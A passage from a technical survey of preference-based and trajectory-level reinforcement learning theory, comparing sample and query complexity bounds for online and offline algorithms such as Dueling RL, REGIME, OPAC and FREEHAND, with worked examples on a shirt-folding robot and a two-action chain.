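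To compare whole trajectories, the base algorithm must be able to learn from each trajectory's total reward. Wang and colleagues use one that searches a list of N candidate transition models. When one exploration policy per round is enough, it needs about H²d_P log N/ε² episodes and κ²d³/ε² comparisons, where d_P measures the complexity of the transition class. Building the comparisons into that algorithm reduces d³ to d, but the number of comparisons then depends on the transitions again.

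The analysis needs many independent answers about the same two runs, which may be hard to get in practice because a person who has judged a pair once will probably give the same answer again. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings of several trajectories. The fixed reference is also a weakness. A run by a random policy is likely to be bad, and comparisons with a bad run become less informative as the learner improves.

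### Exploring first and asking later

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents REGIME, an algorithm that explores without any reward or input from the judge until it has an accurate model of the transitions. It then uses the model to build a list of policy pairs, each time adding the pair whose average features differ most in the directions the list covers least. It can choose every pair before the judge answers because its uncertainty about the rewards depends on the features, not on which trajectory the judge prefers. Finally, it runs all the pairs, sends the resulting trajectories to the judge in one batch, fits the rewards and computes a policy.

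Several people can label the batch at once, and the same trajectories can be used to learn many different rewards. However, the algorithm isn't designed to perform well while it explores, so the guarantee covers only the final policy.

REGIME can need far fewer questions than Dueling RL. Without the dependence on H, Zhan and colleagues' figure for Dueling RL is (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs and the same number of questions. REGIME needs as many pairs but only κ²d²/ε² questions. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 features and returns between 0 and 1, the number of questions falls from about 500,000/ε² to 2,600/ε². If returns can differ by 5, though, κ² is about 23,000 and the number falls only from 2.8 million/ε² to 2.3 million/ε². Separating exploration from asking questions helps most when the judge's answers are informative and the environment is hard to learn.

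Including the dependence on H, the number of questions is of order κ²H⁵d²/ε² when each step has its own d reward weights. For visit counts on the unit-step scale, the squared length of the weight vector adds a factor of SA, which gives κ²H⁵(SA)³/ε². A version for linear Markov decision processes doesn't depend on the number of states, but exploration alone takes about H¹⁰d⁶/ε² episodes.

Zhan and colleagues also study a judge who compares two *actions* in the same state. The judge's preference depends on the optimal advantage function, which measures how much return each action would lose if the robot acted perfectly afterwards. Learning from these comparisons takes about κ_adv²H³d²/ε² questions over all steps when the transitions are known. Here κ_adv depends on the largest loss from a single mistake instead of the range of whole returns. If a run of 20 steps can return up to 20 but no single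 mistake loses more than 2, κ² falls from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 91.

This is a big improvement in theory, but it makes the judge's task harder. To say which of two arm movements is better, a person has to predict how an ideal robot would continue from each, and people may not know that even when they can easily recognise a well-folded shirt. The benefit also disappears in tasks where one mistake ruins the whole run.

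### Making the choice of pair computable

Dueling RL, REGIME and the method of Chen and colleagues (2022) all require the learner to find the two policies that differ most in an uncertain direction. No fast method is known for this, even when the states fit in a small table, because dynamic programming fails for the same reason it did with totals. In Dueling RL and its extension, the set of candidate policies can also be exponentially large.

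Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, explore by drawing random reward weights, as Efroni and colleagues did for totals. This makes dynamic programming possible again. Their algorithm also adds noise to its estimates of future value to encourage exploration of the transitions.

The learner then compares a run of the new policy with a run of the policy from the previous round. Christiano and colleagues took both clips from the same policy, but two runs of one policy look more alike as the policy becomes deterministic. The previous policy gives the learner something different to compare with, and it improves along with the learner, unlike Wang and colleagues' τ₀.

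The learner asks for a comparison only if two random draws of the reward disagree, on average, by more than a threshold about the gap between the runs. For linear Markov decision processes on the unit-step scale, the √T term of the regret is of order d³H^(5/2)√(κT). This converts to a sample complexity of about κd⁶H⁵/ε² episodes with κ²d⁵/ε² questions. The powers of d are high, and Wu and Sun say they may be loose. But theirs was the first algorithm for comparisons, even for small tabular problems, with both polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T.

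A higher threshold leads to fewer questions but more regret. If regret grows like T^(1−b), for b up to ½, the number of questions grows like T^(2b). Ignoring all other factors, over a million rounds b = ½ means regret on the order of 1,000 and a question in every round, while b = ¼ means regret on the order of 32,000 and only about 1,000 questions. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues for a simpler setting, which shows that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on T.

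The average loss per round is T^(−b) and the number of questions is T^(2b), so a learner needs about 1/ε² questions to reach an average loss of ε, however many episodes it runs. The question counts of Wang and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues also include a factor of 1/ε². Running more episodes can't replace the judge's answers when the learner needs a more precise estimate of the judge's preferences.

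### Coverability and large state spaces

Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the 2022 one, prove the most general of these results. It doesn't require rewards to be linear or to have a small eluder dimension. The difficulty of the environment enters through a single number, its *coverability*:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π visits the pair (s, a) at step h, and μ_h is any probability distribution over pairs. For a given μ, the maximum is the worst mismatch between μ and any policy's visit probabilities. Coverability is the smallest value of this maximum over all choices of μ. The learner doesn't have to know the best μ, and no policy has to be able to generate it.

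Suppose that in the second step of the shirt example, a slow fold of the flat shirt leaves it half-folded 80% of the time and bunched up otherwise, while a fast fold always bunches it up. The highest probability with which a policy can reach each pair is then 0.8 for half-folded pairs and 1 for bunched-up pairs. The best μ is proportional to these probabilities, and the mismatch is their sum, 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 3.6. In general, C_cov is at most SA, since μ can be uniform, but it can be small even when the number of states is huge. For example, a camera might produce millions of different images of the shirt. If each image comes from one of four underlying conditions, and the condition alone determines how likely each image is, C_cov is at most four times the number of actions.

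The algorithm works with candidate reward functions R and candidate value functions f, where f_h(s, a) is meant to be the best return obtainable from that point on. In each iteration it picks the pair (f, R) with the highest

λ × (predicted value at the start) − (Bellman error of f under R) − (squared error of R on the observed totals)

The *Bellman error* measures how far f_h(s, a) is from the reward R_h(s, a) plus the value that f assigns to the next state. The first term favours optimistic guesses, and the other two penalise guesses that the data contradict. The learner then takes the policy that is best according to f and runs H episodes. In episode h it follows this policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards.

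Switching to the reference policy addresses credit assignment. These mixed policies differ in just one decision when their values of h are neighbouring, so the difference between their average total rewards depends on that decision and on how the reference policy continues. An error in the predicted total reward for a trajectory therefore splits into H errors, each about a single state-action pair. Coverability can control these errors, even though there are far too many trajectories to cover.

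The algorithm needs about C_cov·H²d/ε² iterations on the unit-return scale, where d measures the size of the function classes. With H episodes per iteration, that makes

C_cov·dH³/ε² episodes

or C_cov·dH⁵/ε² on the unit-step scale. The bound is larger by a factor of about H than the one for GOLF, a standard algorithm for per-step rewards. H is also the number of episodes in each iteration, so the gap may come from this way of collecting data and not from the problem itself.

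In small tasks with tables of states and actions, C_cov and d can both be about SA, so the general bound becomes (SA)²H⁵/ε² episodes on the unit-step scale, compared with SAH³/ε² for the best per-step method. With SA = 20 and H = 10, that is 2,000 times as many episodes. The theorem also assumes *completeness*: the learner's function class must contain the updated version of every candidate value function under every candidate reward.

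This assumption is unnecessary when transitions are deterministic. Each reward then equals the value of the current state-action pair minus the best value at the next state, so a candidate value function implies a reward for every step. The learner can fit these implied rewards directly to the trajectory totals, using one episode per iteration. This simpler algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to H⁴/ε² on the unit-return scale, a factor of H more than the general algorithm.

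With comparison feedback, the judge compares each mixed run with a run of the reference policy, and the logistic likelihood replaces the squared error. The algorithm also subtracts the reference policy's estimated value from the predicted value. Without this subtraction, a candidate could look arbitrarily good by adding a constant to every return, since the constant would not affect any comparison. The bound is again of order C_cov·dH³/ε² comparisons, but the proof introduces a factor of 4e^(2β)/β², where β is the judge's sensitivity on the unit-return scale. This factor has a minimum of about 30 at β = 1. A judge with γ = 1 on the unit-step scale has β = H, so at H = 20 the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

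### Why the algorithm fits rewards and values together

It would be simpler to fit the reward function to the totals first and then explore as if it were correct. Chen and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which this approach never finds the best policy. There are two steps with one state each. The action at step one makes no difference, and at step two the learner chooses between a₁ and a₂. It considers two reward functions:

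| Reward function | Step 1 | a₁ at step 2 | a₂ at step 2 | Return with a₁ | Return with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner plays a₂, both reward functions predict 0.39 and fit perfectly. In the worst case, the learner picks the false one, under which a₂ is the better action.

Optimism about values doesn't help the learner. One of its candidate value functions exaggerates the value at the start, predicting 0.59, and also recommends a₂. Under the false reward, every run with a₂ adds 0.04 to that candidate's squared Bellman error and 0.08 to the true value function's, so evidence against the true one accumulates twice as fast. When the exaggerated candidate is eventually eliminated, the learner switches to the value function that matches the false reward, which also recommends a₂. The learner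 therefore never tries a₁ and loses 0.01 in every episode.

With joint fitting, the learner eventually plays a₁ because it can also be optimistic about the *reward*. The true reward with the true value function has no error on the a₂ runs and predicts 0.40. The exaggerated candidate predicts 0.19 more, which adds 0.19λ to its objective, but it loses 0.04 with each run. After about 5λ runs, the true pair has the highest score, ahead of the false reward with its matching value function, which predicts 0.39. The learner then plays a₁ and observes a total of 0.40. The false reward predicted 0.38, so this is the first evidence against it.

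The learner in this example fails because it explores with a single best guess of the reward and ignores how uncertain that guess is. Fitting the reward first can still work in other cases. REGIME does this and has a guarantee, because it has already collected runs that cover every relevant direction. Adding an uncertainty bonus for the reward, as Efroni and colleagues do for totals, would also make the learner try a₁.

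### Are comparisons really no harder than rewards?

The bounds in the table are for unknown transitions, except in the row for action comparisons. Dividing a bound by ε² gives the number of episodes or questions. The meaning of d and the range of returns that κ depends on vary between rows.

| Method | Judge compares | Scale | Episodes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Runs | Unit-return | κ²d² + H⁴SAd + H³S²Ad | Same order |
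| Chen and colleagues (2022), linear case | Runs | Win probability | Hd_P² + d_T² | Same order |
| Wang and colleagues, tables | Single steps | Unit-step | H³SA | κ²H²S²A² |
| Wang and colleagues, general | Runs | Unit-step | H²d_P log N | κ²d³ |
| Zhan and colleagues | Runs | Unit-step | Exploration, plus two per question | κ²H⁵d² |
| Zhan and colleagues | Actions | Unit-step | One per question | κ_adv²H³d² |
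| Wu and Sun | Runs | Unit-step | κd⁶H⁵ | κ²d⁵ |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Runs | Unit-return | C_cov·dH³e^(2β)/β² | Same order |

On the unit-step scale, the highest power of H in the episode count becomes H⁶ for Dueling RL and H⁵ for Chen and colleagues (2025), not counting κ or β. The H² for Wang and colleagues can understate the full horizon dependence, because d_P and log N can also grow with H.

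Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can replace rewards "with small or no extra costs". This is true of the number of episodes, since their interface adds none. But when whole trajectories are compared, the base algorithm must learn from total rewards, so its episode count already includes the episodes needed for credit assignment. The result therefore shows that comparisons need no more episodes than totals do, which is a weaker claim than matching per-step rewards. Chen and colleagues (2025) compare directly with per-step rewards, and their bound has the extra factor of H. They also prove that totals can be exponentially worse than per-step rewards for some classes of reward functions, as a later section explains.

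The claim is weakest on the number of questions. Pacchiano and colleagues call their dependence on d and T nearly optimal "assuming κ to be constant", but κ is constant only if the range of returns, measured against the judge's sensitivity, stays fixed as runs get longer. With γ = 1 on the unit-step scale, κ² grows like e^(2H). If γ shrinks in proportion to 1/H, κ² grows only quadratically, as about 26H², but at H = 100 this still multiplies the number of questions by about 260,000.

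Some of this may be an artefact of the proofs. Dueling RL and Wu and Sun's algorithm compare policies that improve over time, so many of their comparisons should be much less lopsided than the worst case. Their bounds ignore this and treat every answer as if it came from the most lopsided pair possible.

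## Learning from a fixed set of compared trajectories

An offline learner has only a fixed dataset of totals or comparisons, so it can't look for close pairs or try out a promising policy. It can still fit per-step rewards to the labels and then compute the policy with the highest predicted return.

A good fit guarantees accuracy only on runs like those in the dataset. A better policy will produce different runs, and the fitted rewards may be wrong on those. The learner also chooses the policy for its high predicted return, so it tends to choose one whose rewards it overestimates.

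Let μ be the policy that collected the data, and let e(s, a) be the fitted reward minus the true reward. The error in the return of a run τ is e(τ), the sum of e(s, a) along the run. With enough labels, the average of e(τ)² under μ becomes small. But the learner needs the average of e(τ) to be small under some other policy π.

### Two ways to measure coverage

The *trajectory coverage coefficient* compares how often the two policies produce the same complete run:

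C_traj(π) = max over τ of d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ)

Here d^π(τ) is the probability that π produces exactly the run τ. If C_traj is 10, no run is more than ten times as common under π as in the data, so the average squared error under π is at most ten times the error on the data. The *state-action coverage coefficient* compares single steps:

C_sa(π) = max over h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a)

C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because the probability of visiting a pair is a sum over all the runs that pass through it, but it can be far smaller. One example is a chain with one state per step and two actions, L and R, where a fair coin toss chose each action in the data. A policy that always plays R visits each of its pairs with probability 1, and a run in the data visits each of them with probability ½, so C_sa = 2 for any horizon H. A run in the data is RR…R with probability only 1/2^H, so C_traj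 = 2^H, which is over a million at H = 20.

C_sa is the natural measure for per-step feedback, since the learner can check the reward of each state-action pair separately. When the feedback covers only trajectory totals or comparisons, reward errors at different steps can cancel on the data but not under a new policy. This is why earlier guarantees relied on C_traj or something close to it.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives one of these guarantees. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of these reward functions and picks the policy with the highest score. Comparisons reveal only differences in return, so FREEHAND measures each policy's value relative to a reference policy's. The number of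 comparisons it needs depends on the largest ratio, over candidate rewards, between the error for the target policy and the error on the data. In general, the bound on this ratio comes from C_traj.

Zhan and colleagues (2023) also prove lower bounds showing that this kind of coverage is necessary, but their setting is very general. The reward can be any function of the whole run, and the data can come from any distribution over runs. Suppose one sequence of 20 actions earns 1 and every other sequence earns 0. The learner then has to see that sequence or eliminate the others, and having C_sa = 2 does not help.

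If the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, the same chain is much easier. With coin-toss data, the square of their ratio is at most H/2, which is 10 at H = 20, even though C_traj is over a million.

### The change of trajectory measure lemma

Jia and colleagues prove that this works beyond the chain. For any error function e that adds up over steps, and any two policies that act on the current state alone,

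average of e(τ)² under π ≤ constant × H³ × C_sa(π) × average of e(τ)² under μ

The proof rules out errors that cancel on the data but not under π. Suppose the shirt-folding robot's data contain two routes to the half-folded state, and the fitted rewards are 0.3 too high along the first route and 0.3 too low along the second. Both totals would be right only if the rewards for later steps were 0.3 too low after the first route and 0.3 too high after the second. But the data policy acts on the current state alone, so the two groups of runs have the same distribution from the half-folded state onward. If the later rewards are always 0.3 too low, the second group's totals are 0.6 too low, which increases the regression error.

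So if the totals fit well, the error accumulated on the way to a frequently visited state must be nearly the same for every route. Call that error c(s). The error on the rest of the run must then be close to −c(s). A step from s to s′ changes the accumulated error from c(s) to c(s′), so

e(s, a) ≈ c(s′) − c(s)

This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So when a learned reward predicts trajectory totals accurately, any remaining per-step errors are close to errors that cancel on every trajectory, including trajectories outside the data.

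The approximation can fail at states that the data policy rarely visits. If the data policy has probability q of passing through such a state, or through a transition that breaks the approximation, then π has probability at most C_sa(π) × q of doing so. The proof compares the two policies only here, and it does so one step at a time.

One factor of H in the H³ arises because a run can go wrong at any of H steps. The other two arise because small deviations at each step can add up to H times their size, and this total is squared. The constant in the published proof is 7,425, so for the chain the lemma improves on C_traj only at 29 steps or more.

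### A sharper version

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplify the proof and reduce the powers of H. Ren and Xie use the result in this form:

(average of e(τ) under π)² ≤ H × C_sa(π) × average of e(τ)² under μ

The left side is now the square of the average error instead of the average squared error. That is enough for learning, because the error in a policy's predicted value is an average. For the chain at H = 20, the factor on the right is 40. The exact worst case is H + 1 = 21, so a tighter bound could lower this factor by less than half.

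A short derivation uses the advantage functions from earlier. Treat e as if it were a reward, and let V and A be the value and advantage functions of μ under it. The total error of a run is then V at the starting state, plus the advantages of the actions taken, plus terms for luck in the transitions. Under μ these parts are uncorrelated, so their squares add up:

average of e(τ)² under μ ≥ V(s₁)² + Σ_h (average of A_h² under μ)

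Any step with a large advantage therefore increases the error on the data. Under π, the luck averages to zero, leaving V(s₁) plus the average advantage at each step. C_sa limits how much larger the average squared advantage at each step can be under π than on the data. Grouping V(s₁) with the first advantage gives H terms, and the square of their sum is at most H times the sum of their squares.

### Pooled data and states with memory

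Both versions require a data policy that depends only on the current state, which rules out the earlier dataset of half LL and half RR runs. In that example, one wrong set of rewards had errors of 0.4 for L and −0.6 for R at step one, and −0.4 for L and 0.6 for R at step two. These errors add up to zero on LL and RR, but to −1 on RL. Since C_sa is 2, the lemma would give a finite bound, but the actual ratio of squared error on RL to average squared error on the data is 1/0. If coin tosses had chosen the actions instead, half the runs would be RL or LR, and the average squared error on the data would be 0.5.

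This matters because datasets often pool runs from several people or several versions of a program. The sharper bound still holds for pooled data if one contributor acts on the current state alone and that contributor's runs cover the target policy. If that contributor supplies a fraction w of the data, the average squared error on the whole dataset is at least w times the error on that contributor's runs, so the bound holds with C_sa computed for that contributor and divided by w. The LL/RR dataset does not meet this condition because neither contributor's runs cover RL.

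Another remedy is to include more of the history in the state. If the state at step two records the first action, the LL/RR data contain no example of L in the state that follows R. C_sa for RL is then infinite, which correctly indicates that the data don't cover RL.

But more memory also makes coverage harder. When the state contains the whole history, the final state and action together identify the complete run, so C_sa = C_traj. Jia and colleagues point out that this is the usual setup for language models, where the state is all the text so far and each new token is an action. If the target model gives every token of some 100-token answer a probability 10% higher than the data model does, the coefficient is at least 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

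The exponential improvement therefore applies to tasks like robot control, where a compact state summarises the past, but not to token-by-token text generation. Yuan and colleagues use their inequality to analyse a training method for language models, so the coverage coefficient there is also the trajectory coefficient. In their experiments, the method scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO, a widely used alternative, across six mathematics benchmarks. This result supports the method but doesn't test whether coverage of single steps is enough.

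### From fitted rewards to a policy

Jia and colleagues first turn the lemma into a simple procedure for totals. The learner splits the data in half and fits per-step rewards to the first half by least squares. It uses them to fill in a reward at every step of the second half, then runs any offline algorithm designed for per-step rewards. On the unit-return scale, the error in the predicted value of a policy π is of order

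H^(3/2) √(C_sa(π) ln|𝓡| / n)

for n trajectories and a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions. The theorem assumes that the labels are exact totals, but bounded noise on this scale would change only the constant.

The procedure chooses one reward function before it searches for a policy, and the search could return any policy in the class. The guarantee therefore requires a bound on C_sa for every policy in the class, including bad ones. If the data hardly cover a bad policy, its predicted return can be far too high.

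*Pessimism* removes this requirement. Like FREEHAND, the learner considers all the models that fit the data well and scores each policy by its worst case among them. A poorly covered policy gets a low score because it does badly under at least one of these models. The best policy, π*, keeps a fairly high score if the data cover it, so the guarantee depends on coverage only through C_sa(π*). Jia and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm, ARMOR, in this way. It needs about H³C_sa(π*)/ε² trajectories on the unit-return scale.

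### OPAC

Ren and Xie combine pessimism with the sharper inequality in an algorithm called OPAC, short for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. An *actor-critic* method alternates between estimating the values of a policy's actions (the critic) and shifting the policy towards actions with high estimates (the actor). OPAC's critic is a function f_h(s, a), meant to be the return from step h onward, and OPAC fits it together with a per-step reward function r. Three losses measure how well f and r fit the data:

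- The policy loss is the critic's estimate of how much better the current policy is than the data policy. For each step in the data, it takes the critic's value for the current policy's choice and subtracts its value for the action actually taken.
- The Bellman loss is the squared Bellman error of f under r, with the current policy choosing the next action. A correction removes the part caused by random transitions.
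- The reward loss is the squared difference between each label and the sum of r along that run.

In each round, OPAC picks the pair (f, r) that minimises

policy loss + β × (Bellman loss + reward loss)

Minimising the policy loss makes the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data policy. The other two losses prevent the learner from choosing values and rewards that contradict the data. OPAC then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f_h(s, a)/η), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

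Suppose a policy makes a single decision between L and R, and currently always plays R. The rewards estimated from the labels are 0.8 for R and 0.5 for L. If a fraction p of the runs in the data play R, the minimisation reduces R's apparent lead by 1/(βp). With β = 200 and R in half the runs, the lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.29, and the policy keeps playing R. If R appears in only 1% of the runs, the lead shrinks by 0.5, so R appears worse than L and the policy moves back towards L.

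After K rounds, OPAC outputs a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Like the pooled data above, data collected with this mixture would violate the lemma's assumption unless each run is labeled with the policy that produced it.

If K is at least n, the shortfall from the best policy on the unit-step scale is of order

H² √(C_sa(π*) / n)

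which means about H⁴C_sa(π*)/ε² trajectories. The theorem assumes that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that the critic class satisfies the completeness condition for every candidate reward and policy. It also assumes that the learner can solve the joint minimisation exactly, which may be hard with neural networks.

### The bounds on a common scale

The table shows how many trajectories are needed to learn from totals, omitting C_sa/ε² and logarithmic factors. The first two rows account only for error from fitting the rewards, and the offline algorithm run afterward adds further error.

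| Method | Policies the data must cover | Unit-return scale | Unit-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, any offline algorithm | All | H³ | H⁵ |
| The same with the sharper inequality | All | H | H³ |
| Jia and colleagues, pessimistic | Best policy | H³ | H⁵ |
| Ren and Xie, OPAC | Best policy | H² if no step earns more than 1/H | H⁴ |

OPAC thus improves on the earlier pessimistic bound by a factor of H. Jia and colleagues suspected that their lemma caused the extra powers of H. The second row supports this, since the sharper inequality removes two powers of H from the reward error. In OPAC's proof, the reward error also contributes only H³, and the H⁴ comes from the Bellman errors and from estimating the policy loss.

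The logarithmic factors also hide some dependence on the horizon. All these bounds contain the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, a term the papers treat as small. If either action could be the better one at each step of the chain, there are 2^H reward functions to tell apart, and ln|𝓡| is about 0.7H. Including this term raises OPAC's bound for the chain to H⁵/ε² and the pessimistic bound of Jia and colleagues to H⁶/ε². Ren and Xie prove that H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary on a chain of this kind, so OPAC's bound may still be too high by a factor of H there.

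### Comparisons in place of totals

For comparisons, both papers assume the two runs in each pair are drawn independently from the same data policy. They replace least squares with maximum likelihood, and their analyses require a version of the lemma for differences in return.

Jia and colleagues get their result by joining the two runs into one run of 2H steps and reversing the sign of the error in the second half. The total error of the joined run is then the error in the difference between the two runs' returns, so the original lemma applies. For γ = 1 and returns between 0 and V_max, this gives the bound quoted earlier, H^(3/2) V_max exp(2V_max) / √n, times √(C ln|𝓡|), where C is the larger of the two policies' C_sa. One of these policies is the learner's choice, so without pessimism the data again have to cover every policy it might choose.

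They prove a similar bound for direct preference optimisation, which penalises the policy for moving away from the data policy, with a strength they also call β. The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic and that no policy in the class makes any run more than exp(V_max/β) times as likely as the data policy does. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, C_traj can therefore be at most about 22,000. Replacing it with C_sa can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the reduction can grow exponentially with H only if V_max/β grows in proportion to H.

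OPAC needs fewer changes. Comparisons leave one constant shift in all returns undetermined, so Ren and Xie use the variance of e(τ) on the data in place of its average square. The policy loss already compares the current policy with the data policy, so the shift cancels there too. Their bound becomes

√(1 + 1/α_C) × [H² √(C_sa(π*)/n) + √(c_C H C_sa(π*)/n)]

where α_C and c_C depend only on γ and H. They describe this as preserving the leading dependence on H "up to preference-model constants".

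### Whether the horizon dependence survives

Those constants change with H. The definition of α_C is γ²/2 times the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible gaps. On the unit-step scale the largest gap is H, so

1/α_C = (2/γ²) × (exp(γH) + 2 + exp(−γH))

The other constant, c_C, is harmless. It grows only about linearly with γH, so for γ = 1 the second term in the bound stays below the first on long runs. But the number of comparisons is proportional to 1 + 1/α_C, which grows exponentially when γ is fixed. The corresponding factor for Jia and colleagues is exp(4V_max), with V_max = H. For γ = 1:

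| Horizon | 1/α_C (Ren and Xie) | exp(4H) (Jia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 490 million |
| 10 | 44,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 970 million | 6 × 10³⁴ |

If the judge's sensitivity stays the same as runs get longer, neither guarantee remains polynomial in H. Ren and Xie's exponent is a quarter of the other, but at H = 20 their guarantee still requires about a billion times as many comparisons as totals.

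If γ shrinks like 1/H, the exponentials become constants. The factor 1/γ² in 1/α_C then becomes H², which raises Ren and Xie's bound from H⁴ to H⁶. This is probably an artefact of using a single weight β for both the Bellman loss and the comparison loss. With separate weights, the same proof applies 1/α_C only to the error from the comparisons, and the total goes back to H⁴. The next table gives the number of comparisons, leaving out constants, coverage, 1/ε² and logarithmic factors:

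| Bound | γ = 1 | γ = 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | H⁵ exp(4H) | H⁵ |
| Ren and Xie, as stated | H⁴ exp(H) | H⁶ |
| Ren and Xie, with separate weights | H⁴ + H² exp(H) | H⁴ |

The claim that comparisons preserve the horizon dependence therefore holds only with this change to the algorithm and a judge who becomes less sensitive to each unit of reward as runs get longer.

Like the online bounds, these guarantees assume the most lopsided pairs possible, which can be far too pessimistic. In the 20-step chain with coin-toss data, γ = 1, and a reward of 1 for R and 0 for L at every step, returns can differ by 20, but two random runs differ by 3 or less 73% of the time. The slope averages 0.11 across comparisons, compared with 0.25 at a tie. For the quantity that is hardest to estimate, the sum of the twenty gaps between R and L, the comparisons carry about a tenth of the information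 they would if every pair were tied, so the learner needs about ten times as many. The theorem allows for a factor of about a hundred million. A factor that large would require a dataset in which nearly every informative pair is lopsided, such as one that mixes very good runs with very bad ones and has few close pairs within either group.

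## Lower bounds: where trajectory-level feedback costs more

An upper bound shows that some algorithm succeeds with a given amount of data, but a better algorithm might need less. A lower bound applies to every algorithm. To prove one, theorists build several tasks that have different best policies but produce nearly the same data. For example, suppose a learner has to bet on a coin that lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time. In 100 tosses, the two coins differ by only 2 heads on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 5, so any betting rule will often be wrong for at least one of the coins. The lower bound is roughly the loss from a wrong choice times the probability of making one. If the tasks are very similar, the learner loses almost nothing by choosing wrong, and if they are very different, it rarely chooses wrong, so theorists look for the worst case in between.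 The result shows that at least one task in the family is hard, though others may be much easier.

### A chain of hidden choices

Ren and Xie use a chain with H steps and two actions, L and R. Each step has only one state, so there are no transitions to learn. At each step one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each action in the data is drawn independently and uniformly at random, so the state-action coverage coefficient is 2. The learner's policy loses Δ in average reward each time it picks the worse action.

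Each run is labeled H with probability R(τ)/H and 0 otherwise, so the label's average is the return. For example, an inspector might pass or fail each finished shirt, with better folding making a pass more likely. One better action that raises the return by Δ raises the probability of a label of H by only Δ/H.

Consider a single step. About half of the n runs play L there and half play R, so the learner can compare the average labels of the two halves. The true difference is Δ. Each label has a standard deviation of about H/2, which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of H/√n. If Δ is no larger than that, the learner often picks the wrong action. The same thing happens at all H steps, so the total loss is of order

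H × H/√n = H²/√n

Getting this below ε takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories on the unit-step scale.

With H = 100 and a million runs, the standard error is 0.1. If the gap Δ is 0.075, the learner picks the worse action at about 23 of the 100 steps and loses about 1.7 in total. For a million runs, this gap is close to the one that causes the largest loss. With a smaller gap, the learner makes more mistakes but loses less on each, and with a larger gap, it makes far fewer mistakes.

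That calculation covers only a learner who averages labels. To cover every algorithm, Ren and Xie set Δ = H/(16√n) and construct about e^(H/8) action sequences, any two of which differ in at least H/8 steps. One of these sequences is the best policy, and identifying it takes H/8 units of information, but the n labels together provide at most H/32. Fano's inequality then implies that on a long enough chain, any learner picks the wrong sequence at least half the time, so its expected loss is at least H²/(1024√n).

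For H = 100 and a million runs, this guarantees a loss of at least 0.01, far less than 1.7. The constants in the proof are loose, but the powers of H and n are right, because simple averaging achieves them. OPAC's guarantee on this chain is also of order H⁴/ε², so it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### The noise in the label

Ren and Xie compare their result with a 2021 lower bound of order H³/ε² for per-step feedback. They call the extra factor of H "the purely statistical price of compressing" H rewards into one label. But besides replacing H numbers with one, their label is much noisier than a sum of H separate scores would be. At H = 100, the pass-or-fail label has a standard deviation of 50, compared with 5 for a sum of independent step rewards.

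The following calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, separates the two effects. It repeats the single-step argument on the same chain with other labels:

- With per-step rewards, the noise at each step has a standard deviation of about ½, so the standard error of the gap is 1/√n.
- With a sum of independent step rewards, the noise is √H times larger, and the standard error is √(H/n).
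- With comparisons, the judge sees n random pairs of runs. In half of them, the two runs play different actions at a given step. Near a tie, the better action raises its run's chance of winning by γΔ/4. Estimating Δ from those n/2 answers gives a standard error of about 2.8/(γ√n).

In each case the worst possible loss is about 0.17 × H × the standard error. The table's last column gives the number of runs or comparisons needed to get within ε = 1 of the best return when H = 100. The other columns leave out constants.

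| Feedback on the chain | Standard error of one gap | Needed for a loss of ε | H = 100, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | 1/√n | H²/ε² | 290 |
| Sum of independent step rewards | √(H/n) | H³/ε² | 29,000 |
| One label of 0 or H | H/√n | H⁴/ε² | 2.9 million |
| Comparison, γ = 1 | 1/(γ√n) | H²/(γ²ε²) | 2,300 |
| Comparison, γ = 1/√H | 1/(γ√n) | H³/ε² | 230,000 |
| Comparison, γ = 1/H | 1/(γ√n) | H⁴/ε² | 23 million |

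On this chain, a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards needs H times as much data as one that sees each reward, even if the sum has as little noise as possible. Replacing the sum with a pass or fail multiplies the data needed by H again. So only part of the H⁴ comes from compressing H rewards into one number, and the rest comes from the noise Ren and Xie allow in that number.

Comparisons with γ = 1 need less data than totals of either type because the totals in the table are noisy, and their noise grows with H. A judge with γ = 1 prefers a run that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, whether the runs have 5 steps or 500. This is like measuring the gap between the returns with noise of about 2 at any length. Exact totals would be at least as informative as comparisons, since anyone who had them could generate the comparisons. If people are less precise about long runs, the rows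 with smaller γ are more relevant.

### Why totals can look free online

Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that online regret from trajectory totals matches the per-step rate of √(SAH³K) once K is large. This result and Ren and Xie's extra factor of H seem to conflict, but the chain calculation shows how both can hold.

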